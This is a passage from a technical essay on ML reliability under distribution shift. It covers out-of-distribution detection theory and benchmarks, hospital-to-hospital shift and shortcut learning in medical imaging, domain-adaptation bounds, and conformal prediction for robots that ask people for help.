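which is a straight line when plotted against α. Suppose some input occurs in both distributions. It is best to accept it when unfamiliar inputs are rare and to reject it when they are common, so the lowest achievable error follows a line with a bend in it. The training examples contain no information about α. The algorithm has to settle on one straight line, and no straight line can follow the bend.

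Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can remain unlearnable even when no input belongs to both distributions. This second theorem covers types of detector with a finite VC dimension, a measure of complexity that is finite for ordinary networks of a fixed size. It also assumes that the detector could reject any given input and that there is no limit on how many inputs it can accept.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the negative result to detectors of any complexity, and to a weaker definition of learnability in which the number of examples needed may differ from one situation to the next. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the examples can't show whether a gap belongs to the familiar distribution or the unfamiliar one. The paper also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection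 is learnable whenever a class simple enough for ordinary learning contains a perfect detector.

Detection becomes learnable under stronger restrictions, including these:

| Restriction on what can occur | Result |
|---|---|
| No overlap, and a finite number of possible inputs | Learnable with a large enough network (Fang and colleagues) |
| A known minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, all within a bounded region | Learnable (Fang and colleagues) |
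| A finite number of possible familiar distributions, within a bounded region | Learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, one detector is close to the best against every permitted unfamiliar one (Fang and colleagues) |
| No overlap, familiar inputs within a region of known size, and a known limit on how sharply one of the densities can change | Learnable (Garov and Chaudhuri) |

In the minimum-distance row, every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, so a detector can accept whatever lies within τ of a training example. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will reject fewer and fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate. Fang and colleagues take this as theoretical support for far-OOD detection, where the new images differ in both content and style. In near-OOD detection, the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images may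 overlap, in which case the negative results apply.

Digital images technically satisfy the condition in the first row, since there are only finitely many of them. One algorithm that works in that case memorises its examples and accepts only those. But there are about 10^362,507 possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so no camera will ever collect enough examples to make this useful.

In the journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar results for AUROC, so the difficulty is not just in choosing the threshold. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. The theorems still allow a good detector for a particular factory or runway. But if an OOD detector is used to check the assumption behind Langford's bound, a guarantee for the detector needs its own assumption about distributions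 from which nobody has drawn any examples.

### Results in 2026

Recent benchmarks show how much performance depends on which unfamiliar images are used. The table gives AUROC values from *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) and *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026). All the classifiers learned the ImageNet-1k categories. GEN is another score based on the classifier's output, while ReAct and ASH adjust the network's internal values before computing a score.

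| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.90 | *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* |
| Energy | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.93 | *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* |
| GEN | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.95 | *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* |
| ReAct, on a ResNet-50 network | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors* |
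| Softmax, on a Swin-T network | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.86 | *Vendi Novelty Scores* |
| ASH, on a Swin-T network | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.46 | *Vendi Novelty Scores* |

Most of these detectors easily identify wild species as unfamiliar but have difficulty with neighbouring ImageNet categories. ASH, a published detection method, did worse than guessing on every dataset when combined with the Swin-T network, so a detector's results on one classifier are a poor predictor of its results on another.

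Larger networks do better. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors on a large network, EVA02-L-448, and reported the best result for each dataset. On SSB-hard, the best AUROC was 0.927 and the best FPR95 was 33.1%. These figures somewhat overstate the performance a developer can expect, because a developer has to choose one detector before knowing which kind of image will arrive.

Suppose a system with that FPR95 receives 10,000 images, of which 10 show unfamiliar objects. It would flag about 7 of the 10. It would also flag about 500 familiar images, since the threshold rejects 5% of them, so roughly one flag in 75 would be correct.

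The benchmarks themselves contain errors. To clean them, the NINCO paper took 400 images from each popular dataset and removed every one that contained an ImageNet-1k object. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports that only 208 of the 400 images from SSB-hard remained. The best AUROC on those images rose from 0.927 to 0.944, so mislabelled images explain some of the remaining error but not most of it.

### Larger models, more models and known outliers

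The title of *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) sums up the optimistic reply to Li and colleagues. A network trained only on images of cats, airplanes and trucks doesn't need to distinguish cats from dogs, but one trained on a vast range of images probably already represents the difference.

Li and colleagues' own figures partly support this. When they scored images by their largest logit, FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 80% for ResNet-50 and 45% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger network trained on internet-scale data. But even with the larger network, the oracle's irreducible error was above 5%, and the best real detector performed much worse than the oracle.

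Some of the improvement also arises because the "unfamiliar" objects were not really new to some networks. Li and colleagues saw a jump in performance on ImageNet-OOD among networks that had first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which both ImageNet-OOD and SSB-hard are drawn.

Broad training helps less when the task is unlike anything on the internet. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million industrial images, includes a task involving almonds. On that task, three detectors built on CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, generally did worse than specialised methods.

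Another common remedy is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning that an object is unfamiliar. But this disagreement reflects how little data the networks have had. It shrinks as they see more training images, and they may then agree even about objects they were never trained on. Li and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a related method, which tracks uncertainty in the weights of the last layer. The method became worse at detecting unfamiliar objects as the number of training images grew.

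A developer can also train the network on examples of unfamiliar objects. In outlier exposure, the network learns to give equal probability to every category for these examples. Li and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10. Detection improved for most of the new datasets but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. The classifier's accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%, because the network had learned to assign low confidence to a wide range of images, including some it could otherwise have recognised.

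Outlier exposure also seems to help most on objects similar to the outliers used in training. *AOE* (2026) reports that, for a network trained on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.999 on Tiny ImageNet but only 0.77 to 0.84 on five other datasets. This is probably because the training outliers resembled Tiny ImageNet, as they did in Li and colleagues' experiment.

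Adding an "other" category has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice. This may be good enough for a factory whose operators know which foreign objects fall onto its conveyor belt, but nobody can list everything that might appear on a public road.

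### A detector as one layer of a safety case

In their survey, Hodge and colleagues treat a detector as only one piece of evidence in a safety case, alongside the ODD, separate datasets for training and verification, and tests by people who did not build the network. The developer must also decide in advance what the system does after an alarm and how engineers will investigate the cause. Hodge and colleagues want detection to work at several levels, from the distribution of the data to the behaviour of other road users and the wider environment.

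On this view, a detector can miss some unfamiliar objects if another safeguard catches most of them. How much the second safeguard helps depends on whether its failures are independent of the first's, a question that also arises with TaxiNet's successive errors. If two detectors each miss 30% of unfamiliar objects, 9% get past both when the misses are independent, and 30% when both detectors miss the same objects.

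Softmax and Mahalanobis scores from one network are unlikely to be independent, because both are calculated from the same features. A dog the network was never trained on will pass both checks if its features match a cat's. Li and colleagues found that combining the two kinds of score helped with textures but gave no consistent advantage on wild species or ImageNet-OOD. A radar that measures the distance to an obstacle is a better second layer, since it works without identifying the obstacle. The developer would still have to estimate how often the camera's detector and the radar fail together, which requires examples of the unfamiliar objects that the system will meet.

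## Medical image models moved to another hospital

A network often becomes less accurate when it moves from one hospital to another, even though it usually meets no new kinds of object. The task and the diseases are the same, and a radiologist would find the images ordinary. Researchers have studied this closely in medical imaging, where several hospitals have labelled large collections of images for the same task.

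### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a standard image network to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They used the Indiana images only to test the pneumonia networks, and no NIH or Mount Sinai patient was in both the training set and the test set. The table gives AUROC, the chance that the network scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it.

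| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH or Mount Sinai did worse on the other hospital's images. Their lower scores at Indiana could be due to chance, because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, far better than it did on either hospital's images separately.

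Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. In the pooled test set, about 90% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs look like, therefore gives an AUROC of 0.861.

A network can follow this rule only if it can tell where an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do that, and it correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But the network didn't need the token, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

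To test whether the pneumonia networks used this, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUROC was 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 at Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC was 0.899 on pooled images and 0.641 at Indiana. There were too few cases at Indiana to be sure that performance fell there, but it clearly did not rise as it did on the pooled images.

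### How a shortcut passes the test

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the correct answer in the training data but is not what the network is supposed to recognise. Suppose half of a developer's images come from hospital A, where 90% of patients have pneumonia, and half from hospital B, where 10% do. A network that predicts pneumonia based only on whether the metal token is the kind used at A is right on 90% of the held-out images, and Langford's bound applies. At a third hospital that uses A's kind of token but has B's rate of pneumonia, the same network is right 10% of the time.

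Splitting the test score by hospital would expose this shortcut, but someone has to know which split to make. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient X-rays from emergency department X-rays without error. Zech and colleagues discovered why only when they looked through the images. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were archived with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common among inpatients (41.1%) than among emergency patients (32.8%), so even a network meant for one hospital could use the department as a shortcut to predict pneumonia.

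Testing at other hospitals does not catch every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which can be easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. Zech and colleagues point out that a network might learn to detect the tube instead. Since hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the network could score well across hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated emergency patients, who most need the diagnosis.

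### Ten networks and an unfamiliar camera

At NIH and Mount Sinai, a network could do better on the training data by using the shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a different problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data.

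D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies had the same design and training images, and differed only in the random numbers that set some of their weights at the start of the last training stage. On 287 images from a type of camera absent from training, the ten AUROC values varied more than on the 3,712 ordinary test images, and the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). They also compared the probabilities that two of the copies gave. These matched the true frequency of disease about equally well on each of the four familiar types of camera, but on the fifth type the match clearly differed between the two copies.

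The retinal test was small, but a larger one used ordinary photographs. Fifty copies of an ImageNet classifier had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

A test score therefore cannot identify a network's operating domain, even when combined with knowledge of the training images and design. Two networks can match on all three when only one of them works on the fifth camera, so the developer has to test each network on that camera. Retraining raises the same difficulty, because evidence that last year's version worked on a camera may not apply to this year's, even if only the random numbers have changed.

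### Moving between hospitals in 2025 and 2026

Some recent networks lose little performance when moved to another hospital. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* reports that networks trained on one large collection of chest X-rays lost only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points of AUROC when tested on two others. Losses were larger for breast imaging in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, where every model did worse on outside data and the average loss was 12 points.

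A good overall score can also hide a serious weakness. In *External validation of a top-ranked model*, Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026) tested a network that had come second in a 2020 competition to find blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. On 1,038 patients in Dresden, its AUROC was 0.94. It detected a clot in all 136 patients who had one in a main artery, but missed 55 of the 303 whose clots reached only the middle-sized branches and 45 of the 72 with clots only in the smallest branches. The competition had not covered the smallest clots, so the network was partly working outside its intended conditions.

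Networks can still recognise which hospital an image came from. Pathologists stain tissue before examining it, and the result varies between laboratories. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large networks for tissue images and found that all of them strongly encode the medical centre. When classifiers built on these networks confused two types of cancer, it was often because images from the same centre resembled each other. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the features of nine of the ten networks were enough to predict the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy.

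Developers can reduce the problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes extra training that made every network tested more robust to a change of centre. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, the best networks lost 6% to 10% of their accuracy on slides stained elsewhere. Adding a few such slides to the training set removed much of the loss, but those slides must be labelled.

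### A bound on the error at the new hospital

A hospital that is considering a network may have thousands of its own images but no correct answers for them, because expert labelling is expensive. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound on the network's error there. Without a term that allows for limited samples, it reads

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

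Here h is the network, H is the set of all networks that training could have produced, S (for "source") is the home hospital, and T (for "target") is the new one. The bound applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has pneumonia.

- ε_S(h) is the network's error rate at home, which an ordinary test estimates.
- d(S, T) measures how much the images differ. Any two networks in H disagree on some share of the images at home and some share at the new hospital. The largest gap between those two shares, over all pairs of networks, is ½ d. Estimating it takes no labels. The developer trains a classifier to tell the two hospitals' images apart, and the better it does, the larger d is.
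- λ is the lowest total error, home plus new, that any single network in H could achieve. It includes an error rate at the new hospital, so nobody can estimate it without labels from there.

The proof compares h with h\*, the network that achieves λ. At the original hospital, one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so they disagree on at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*) of the images. Their disagreement rate at the new hospital can be higher by at most ½ d. Whenever h is wrong there, either it disagrees with h\* or h\* is also wrong, and the second case adds at most ε_T(h\*). The two error rates of h\* add up to λ.

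If the home error is 5%, ½ d is 3% and λ is 2%, the error at the new hospital is at most 10%. The developer can measure the 5% and the 3%, but has to assume the 2%.

The term d is also a problem with modern networks. Zech and colleagues' classifier could tell NIH images from Mount Sinai images almost perfectly. If H contains networks like that one, ½ d is about 0.999, and the bound allows an error rate of nearly 100%. Restricting H to classifiers too simple to recognise the hospital would reduce d but would probably raise λ, because such classifiers may be poor at finding pneumonia at any hospital.

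### Two new hospitals with the same images

No method can do without λ unless it makes some other assumption about the new hospital's labels.

Imagine that two new hospitals, B and C, each supply 1,000 unlabelled X-rays, and the two sets are identical pixel for pixel. In each set, 200 images show a faint shadow of a kind that never appeared at the original hospital. The shadow is pneumonia at B, but at C, where many patients once had tuberculosis, it is an old scar. The network answers "pneumonia" for all 200 and gets the other 800 right, so its accuracy is 100% at B and 80% at C.

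A method for predicting accuracy works from the network, the home data and the 1,000 images, which are the same for both hospitals, so it makes the same prediction for both. A prediction of 100% is 20 points too high for C, and a prediction of 80% is 20 points too low for B. A prediction of 90% is off by 10 points for each. Collecting more images would not help, because the hospitals differ only in their labels.

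*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) uses the same idea to prove a result about learning. The home examples lie at the odd-numbered points on a line and the new ones at the even-numbered points. Packing the points more closely makes the distance d as small as one likes. But no point belongs to both sets, so the home labels don't determine whether the even points are all positive or all negative. Whatever a learner answers, its error rates in those two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher. Both cases are pure covariate shift, because no input's label changes.

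Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a limit on predicting accuracy when the data changes. Suppose someone knows the full distribution of images and labels at the original hospital, and how often each image occurs at the new one. They can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy at the new hospital only if their assumptions about the shift also determine how likely each label is for each image there.

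Hospitals B and C are invented, but labels also differ between real hospitals. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at NIH or Indiana. The argument doesn't rule out methods that usually work. Such a method has worked because of some regularity in the hospitals where people tried it, which the next hospital may not share.

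### Assumptions that make prediction possible

One such assumption is covariate shift with overlap, which means that the same image would have the same correct answer at both hospitals, and that every kind of image found at the new hospital also occurs at home. The developer can then predict accuracy at the new hospital by reweighting the home test results to match its mix of images. Suppose portable scanners took 10% of the home images, and the network is right on 70% of those and 90% of the rest, or 88% overall. If portable scanners take 60% of the images at the new hospital, the predicted accuracy there is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 90% = 78%.

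Overlap is hard to establish for images. Since X-rays are almost never identical, the developer has to group them by some feature, such as the scanner, and assume that the grouping captures everything that matters. The fifth retinal camera had no counterpart in the training data, so there would have been no images to reweight. If a classifier can identify the hospital from nearly every image, as at NIH and Mount Sinai, the two sets of images hardly overlap.

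A different assumption can give a different accuracy estimate from the same data. Suppose half of the home patients are ill, and a shadow appears in 90% of the ill and 30% of the well. A network that answers "ill" whenever it detects a shadow is right 80% of the time. At home 60% of images have a shadow, but at the new hospital only 36% do. Under covariate shift, the chance of illness given a shadow, or given no shadow, is the same as at home, and the accuracy is 83%. Under label shift, the illness looks the same but is rarer, so 10% of the new patients are ill and the accuracy is 72%. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no method can be right under both assumptions. The choice matters in practice because illness rates can vary widely between hospitals, as in Zech and colleagues' data, where the rate of pneumonia ranged from 1% to 34%.

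Many recent methods assume instead that the relation between the network's confidence and its accuracy stays stable. Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of home images below it equals the network's error rate on home images. If the network is wrong on 10% of home images, and 10% of them have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 25% of the new hospital's images fall below 0.7, the predicted error rate there is 25%. On newly collected photographs of the ImageNet categories, the predictions of the method's better version were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. They were off by 7 to 18 points when the familiar categories contained new subtypes, such as breeds of dog absent from training.

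*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for medicine in a tool called MOVAL, which adjusts confidence separately for each class. Li and colleagues tested it on three classification tasks, one of which used skin lesion images from seven other institutions. On average, its predictions of accuracy were off by 3.1 points. Its predictions of sensitivity, the share of actual cases the network finds, were off by 15.8 points, and sensitivity is often what a hospital most needs to know. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no guarantee is possible under arbitrary shift, and they recommend labelling a small sample if the relation between confidence and correctness may have changed. D'Amour and colleagues' two retinal networks show how that relation can change. It was nearly the same for both networks on four types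 of camera but differed between them on the fifth.

Agreement between networks is another possible guide to accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that many networks' accuracy on a new dataset, plotted against their accuracy on the original one, often falls close to a straight line, although the relation was weaker for tissue images from a new hospital. Drawing that line requires labels for the new dataset. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) avoids this by plotting how often pairs of networks give the same answer on each dataset, which requires no labels. When these points also form a line, it has nearly the same slope and position as the accuracy line, so a developer can use it to predict accuracy on the new dataset. The paper does not claim that this always works.

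*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced a case in which the relation reversed, and networks that were more accurate on data like their training data were less accurate on new data. This happened when the training data combined many wrong labels with a shortcut, but not in an experiment where training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels. Medical data can easily have both wrong labels and a shortcut. At NIH and Mount Sinai, software labelled the images from radiologists' written reports and made some errors, and the hospital itself was a shortcut.

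Ranking networks may be easier than predicting their accuracy. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models without labels from the new hospital. In the best case, the rank correlation with their true order was 0.943, meaning that only two adjacent models were swapped. A ranking helps a hospital choose between networks, but the best of them may still not be good enough.

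A developer who knows what will change can also simulate the change. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulated changes of scanner and patient group, and the predicted changes in performance had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones. As with the runway generators, the accuracy of the predictions depends on how faithful the simulated images are.

Labelling a random sample of the new hospital's images makes all of these assumptions unnecessary. By Hoeffding's inequality, 600 images are enough to be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most five percentage points above the rate in the sample, whatever has changed since training. But if only 1% of the images show pneumonia, as in Indiana, those 600 will include about six cases, too few to establish what share of cases the network finds.

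## Robots that ask for help when they are unsure

Developers can use a labelled sample to estimate a system's error rate and also to determine when the system should ask a person instead of acting on its own answer. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, uses labelled cases to turn a model's scores into a set of candidate answers. The developer chooses the coverage, the probability that the set contains the correct answer. The method works with any model, even an inaccurate one.

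*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Its system, KnowNo, uses a large language model to choose the robot's next step. In one test, the robot was told to place the bowl in the microwave, but there were two bowls, one plastic and one metal. Language models often give wrong answers with high confidence, and here choosing the metal bowl could start a fire.

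### From an instruction to a question

KnowNo handles each instruction in four steps:

1. The language model receives a text description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four different candidate steps, labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The program presents the options to the model as a multiple-choice question. The probability the model gives to each letter is its confidence in that option. (Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences would favour short ones.)
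3. The program keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the correct option or, if it is missing, stops the robot.

Conformal prediction supplies the threshold. With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target, the calculation goes like this:

1. Collect 99 scenarios of the kind the robot will meet, and have a person mark the correct option in each.
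2. Give each scenario a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. A confidence of 0.95 gives a score of 0.05, and a confidence of 0.15 gives 0.85.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold q. In general, with n cases and an error target ε, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. In a new scenario, keep every option for which 1 minus the confidence is at most q.

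Suppose q is 0.78, so an option needs a confidence of at least 0.22 to qualify. If the model gives 0.52 to the plastic bowl and 0.31 to the metal one, both qualify and the robot asks. If the instruction mentions the plastic bowl and the confidences become 0.93 and 0.04, only the plastic bowl qualifies and the robot goes ahead.

### Why the hit rate holds

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Any of the 100 cases is therefore equally likely to come last. Cases drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable.

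Let s be the new scenario's score for its correct option, which nobody knows yet. The set misses the correct option only if s is greater than q, the 90th smallest calibration score. Then at least 90 calibration scores are smaller than s, so s ranks between 91st and 100th when all 100 scores are sorted from smallest to largest. If no two scores are equal, exchangeability makes every rank equally likely, so the chance of this is 10%. Ties can only reduce that chance. The set therefore contains the correct option with probability at least 90%.

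*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the general version, in which the set's coverage is at least 1 − ε and, without ties, at most 1 − ε + 1/(n + 1).

The proof doesn't depend on how good the model is. A worse model has less confidence in the correct options, which raises q, enlarges the sets and makes the robot ask more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. The share of correct plans was still 87%, against a target of 85%, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%.

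The promised 10% error rate is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new scenarios, so a developer who draws 99 easy cases gets a threshold that is too strict. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) bounds how far the error rate can then exceed 10%, using the same margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a test score. For 99 cases and 95% confidence, that margin is about 12 percentage points, and Vovk's exact version reduces it to about 5. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases and wanted 99% confidence that errors would stay below 15%, so they had to calibrate for about 11%.

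### How often the robot asked

In an office kitchen, a mobile robot followed often ambiguous instructions to pick up objects and put them in a drawer or one of three bins. In another test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which appeared in the text. Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with "Simple Set", which adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reaches a chosen level. They tuned that level so that Simple Set planned as well as KnowNo, which allowed them to compare how often each method asked for help.

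| Test | Method | Target | Plan correct | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | tuned to match | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | tuned to match | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
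| Sorting food | Never asks | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |

KnowNo came close to its target both times. The success rate means little without the rate of asking, because a robot that asked at every step would plan perfectly if the person always answered correctly. In the sorting test, KnowNo needed help in 92% of trials to get 76% of the plans right. The tests were deliberately ambiguous, and clearer instructions should lead to fewer questions. When the model stated in words whether it was certain, the user had no way to choose a success rate.

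The guarantee covers the plan and assumes that the text describes the scene correctly, that the person answers faithfully and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. The kitchen robot had a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single check can cover all of this for an agent run by a language model, because facts about the request, the surroundings and the movement become available at different times.

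In the food-sorting task, each step depends on the one before, so the steps in a trial are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole trial as one case and score it by the lowest confidence in any of its correct steps. If those confidences are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the trial scores 0.4. The threshold set from these scores applies at every step. If the lowest confidence passes, they all do, so the 25% error limit covers the entire trial.

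### Right by day and wrong at night

Conformal prediction provides only a marginal guarantee, which, like an ordinary test score, averages over all cases. Suppose a household robot receives 1,000 instructions, 950 by day and 50 at night, when its camera often confuses objects. Its prediction set contains the correct step in 875 daytime cases and 25 night-time cases. Overall coverage is the guaranteed 90%, but it is 92% by day and 50% at night. If the set at night holds a single wrong step, the robot carries it out without asking. More calibration data with the same mix of day and night would only estimate the overall 90% more precisely.

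Vovk measured a gap like this in a spam filter with a 5% error target. Over eight random splits of the data, the sets missed the correct label for 3.64% of genuine emails and 9.06% of spam.

The ideal remedy would be a conditional guarantee, under which the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time at every input. Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), proved that no useful method can provide this without assumptions about the distribution. If a method provided this guarantee for every possible distribution, then at almost any input that has no chance of recurring exactly, its set would have to include each possible answer at least 90% of the time. With KnowNo's five options, the average set would contain at least 4.5 of them, and at most one scenario in eight could leave a single option. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive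 inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates the result for numerical predictions, where the intervals would have infinite expected length.

To see why, suppose a method leaves out "use the metal bowl" more than 10% of the time for some group of inputs. Pick a part of that group so small that a new case has a one-in-a-million chance of landing in it. The chance that any of 99 calibration cases lands there is about one in 10,000. Now imagine a second world that differs only inside this small region, where the metal bowl is always correct. The calibration data almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the method leaves out the metal bowl about as often as before. In the second world every omission is an error, so the method violates its guarantee. The same argument applies to every option, so a method that meets the guarantee cannot leave out any of them more than 10%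 of the time.

The same difficulty arose with the two hospitals that had identical images and different diagnoses, but here it occurs within a region of inputs too small to sample. The method can avoid it for inputs that recur by calibrating on earlier cases of exactly the same input, but a robot rarely meets exactly the same scene twice. Statisticians can also get closer to a conditional guarantee as data accumulate if they assume that the relation between inputs and answers changes smoothly, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

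Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could offer a weaker guarantee of 90% set coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. Aiming for 99% coverage overall is a crude way to achieve this. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, 1% of all cases would be at most 10% of that group. Barber and colleagues proved that, for numerical predictions, no method can do essentially better. With 99 calibration cases, aiming for 99% instead of 90% would raise the threshold from the 90th smallest score to the largest.

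### Groups named in advance

A guarantee can hold for particular groups if someone names them beforehand. In the simplest version, the developer calibrates each group separately, and the earlier proof applies within each one. When Vovk did this for the two labels in his spam data, the error rates became 5.10% for email and 5.15% for spam.

This approach needs a lot of data. Vovk suggests keeping a typical group above about 100 cases. If 5% of instructions arrive at night, collecting 100 night-time cases takes about 2,000 scenarios, or seven and a half hours of labelling at the speed Ren and colleagues report for single-step tasks. That is manageable for one group, but ten yes-or-no conditions, such as night, visitors or a wet floor, combine into 1,024 groups, which would need more than 100,000 cases at 100 each.

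*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) allows groups to overlap, so "night" and "visitors" can each have a guarantee without a separate group for visitors at night. Visitors at night then have no guarantee of their own. Rare groups remain difficult for simpler methods of this kind. In a bound from *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), the possible shortfall in set coverage is inversely proportional to the group's share of cases, so it is ten times larger for a 1% group than for a 10% group.

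Someone also has to identify a group before the system can be calibrated for it. TaxiNet's developers could have calibrated separately for morning, afternoon and cloudy conditions, but until the failures were discovered they had little reason to single out images containing the aircraft's own shadow.

### Reweighting for a shift, and adjusting as it happens

When the robot moves to a new building, the calibration cases and the new ones are no longer exchangeable. Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee under covariate shift, using the same kind of reweighting that can predict a network's accuracy at a new hospital. Each calibration score is weighted by how many times more common its input is in the new setting than in the old one. The threshold is the score below which 90% of the total weight lies. That total includes the new case's weight, which is assigned to a score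 of infinity as a precaution.

They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 90.2% coverage on data like the calibration data, but only 82.2% after an artificial shift. Using the correct weights raised coverage to 90.8% on the shifted data.

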